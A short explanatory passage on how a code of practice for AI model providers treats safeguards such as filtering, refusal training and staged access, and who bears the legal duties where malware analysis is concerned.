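The code doesn't require a lab to refuse a file just because it mentions a weapon. Its examples of safeguards include filtering a model's inputs or outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and opening access in stages to vetted users. A lab could therefore defend either blocking such files or limiting the model's output, if it could show that the remaining risk was acceptable. The Commission can fine companies that break the underlying law, but it hasn't published a decision on malware analysis. The duties apply to the company that provides the model, not to analysts who only use it.
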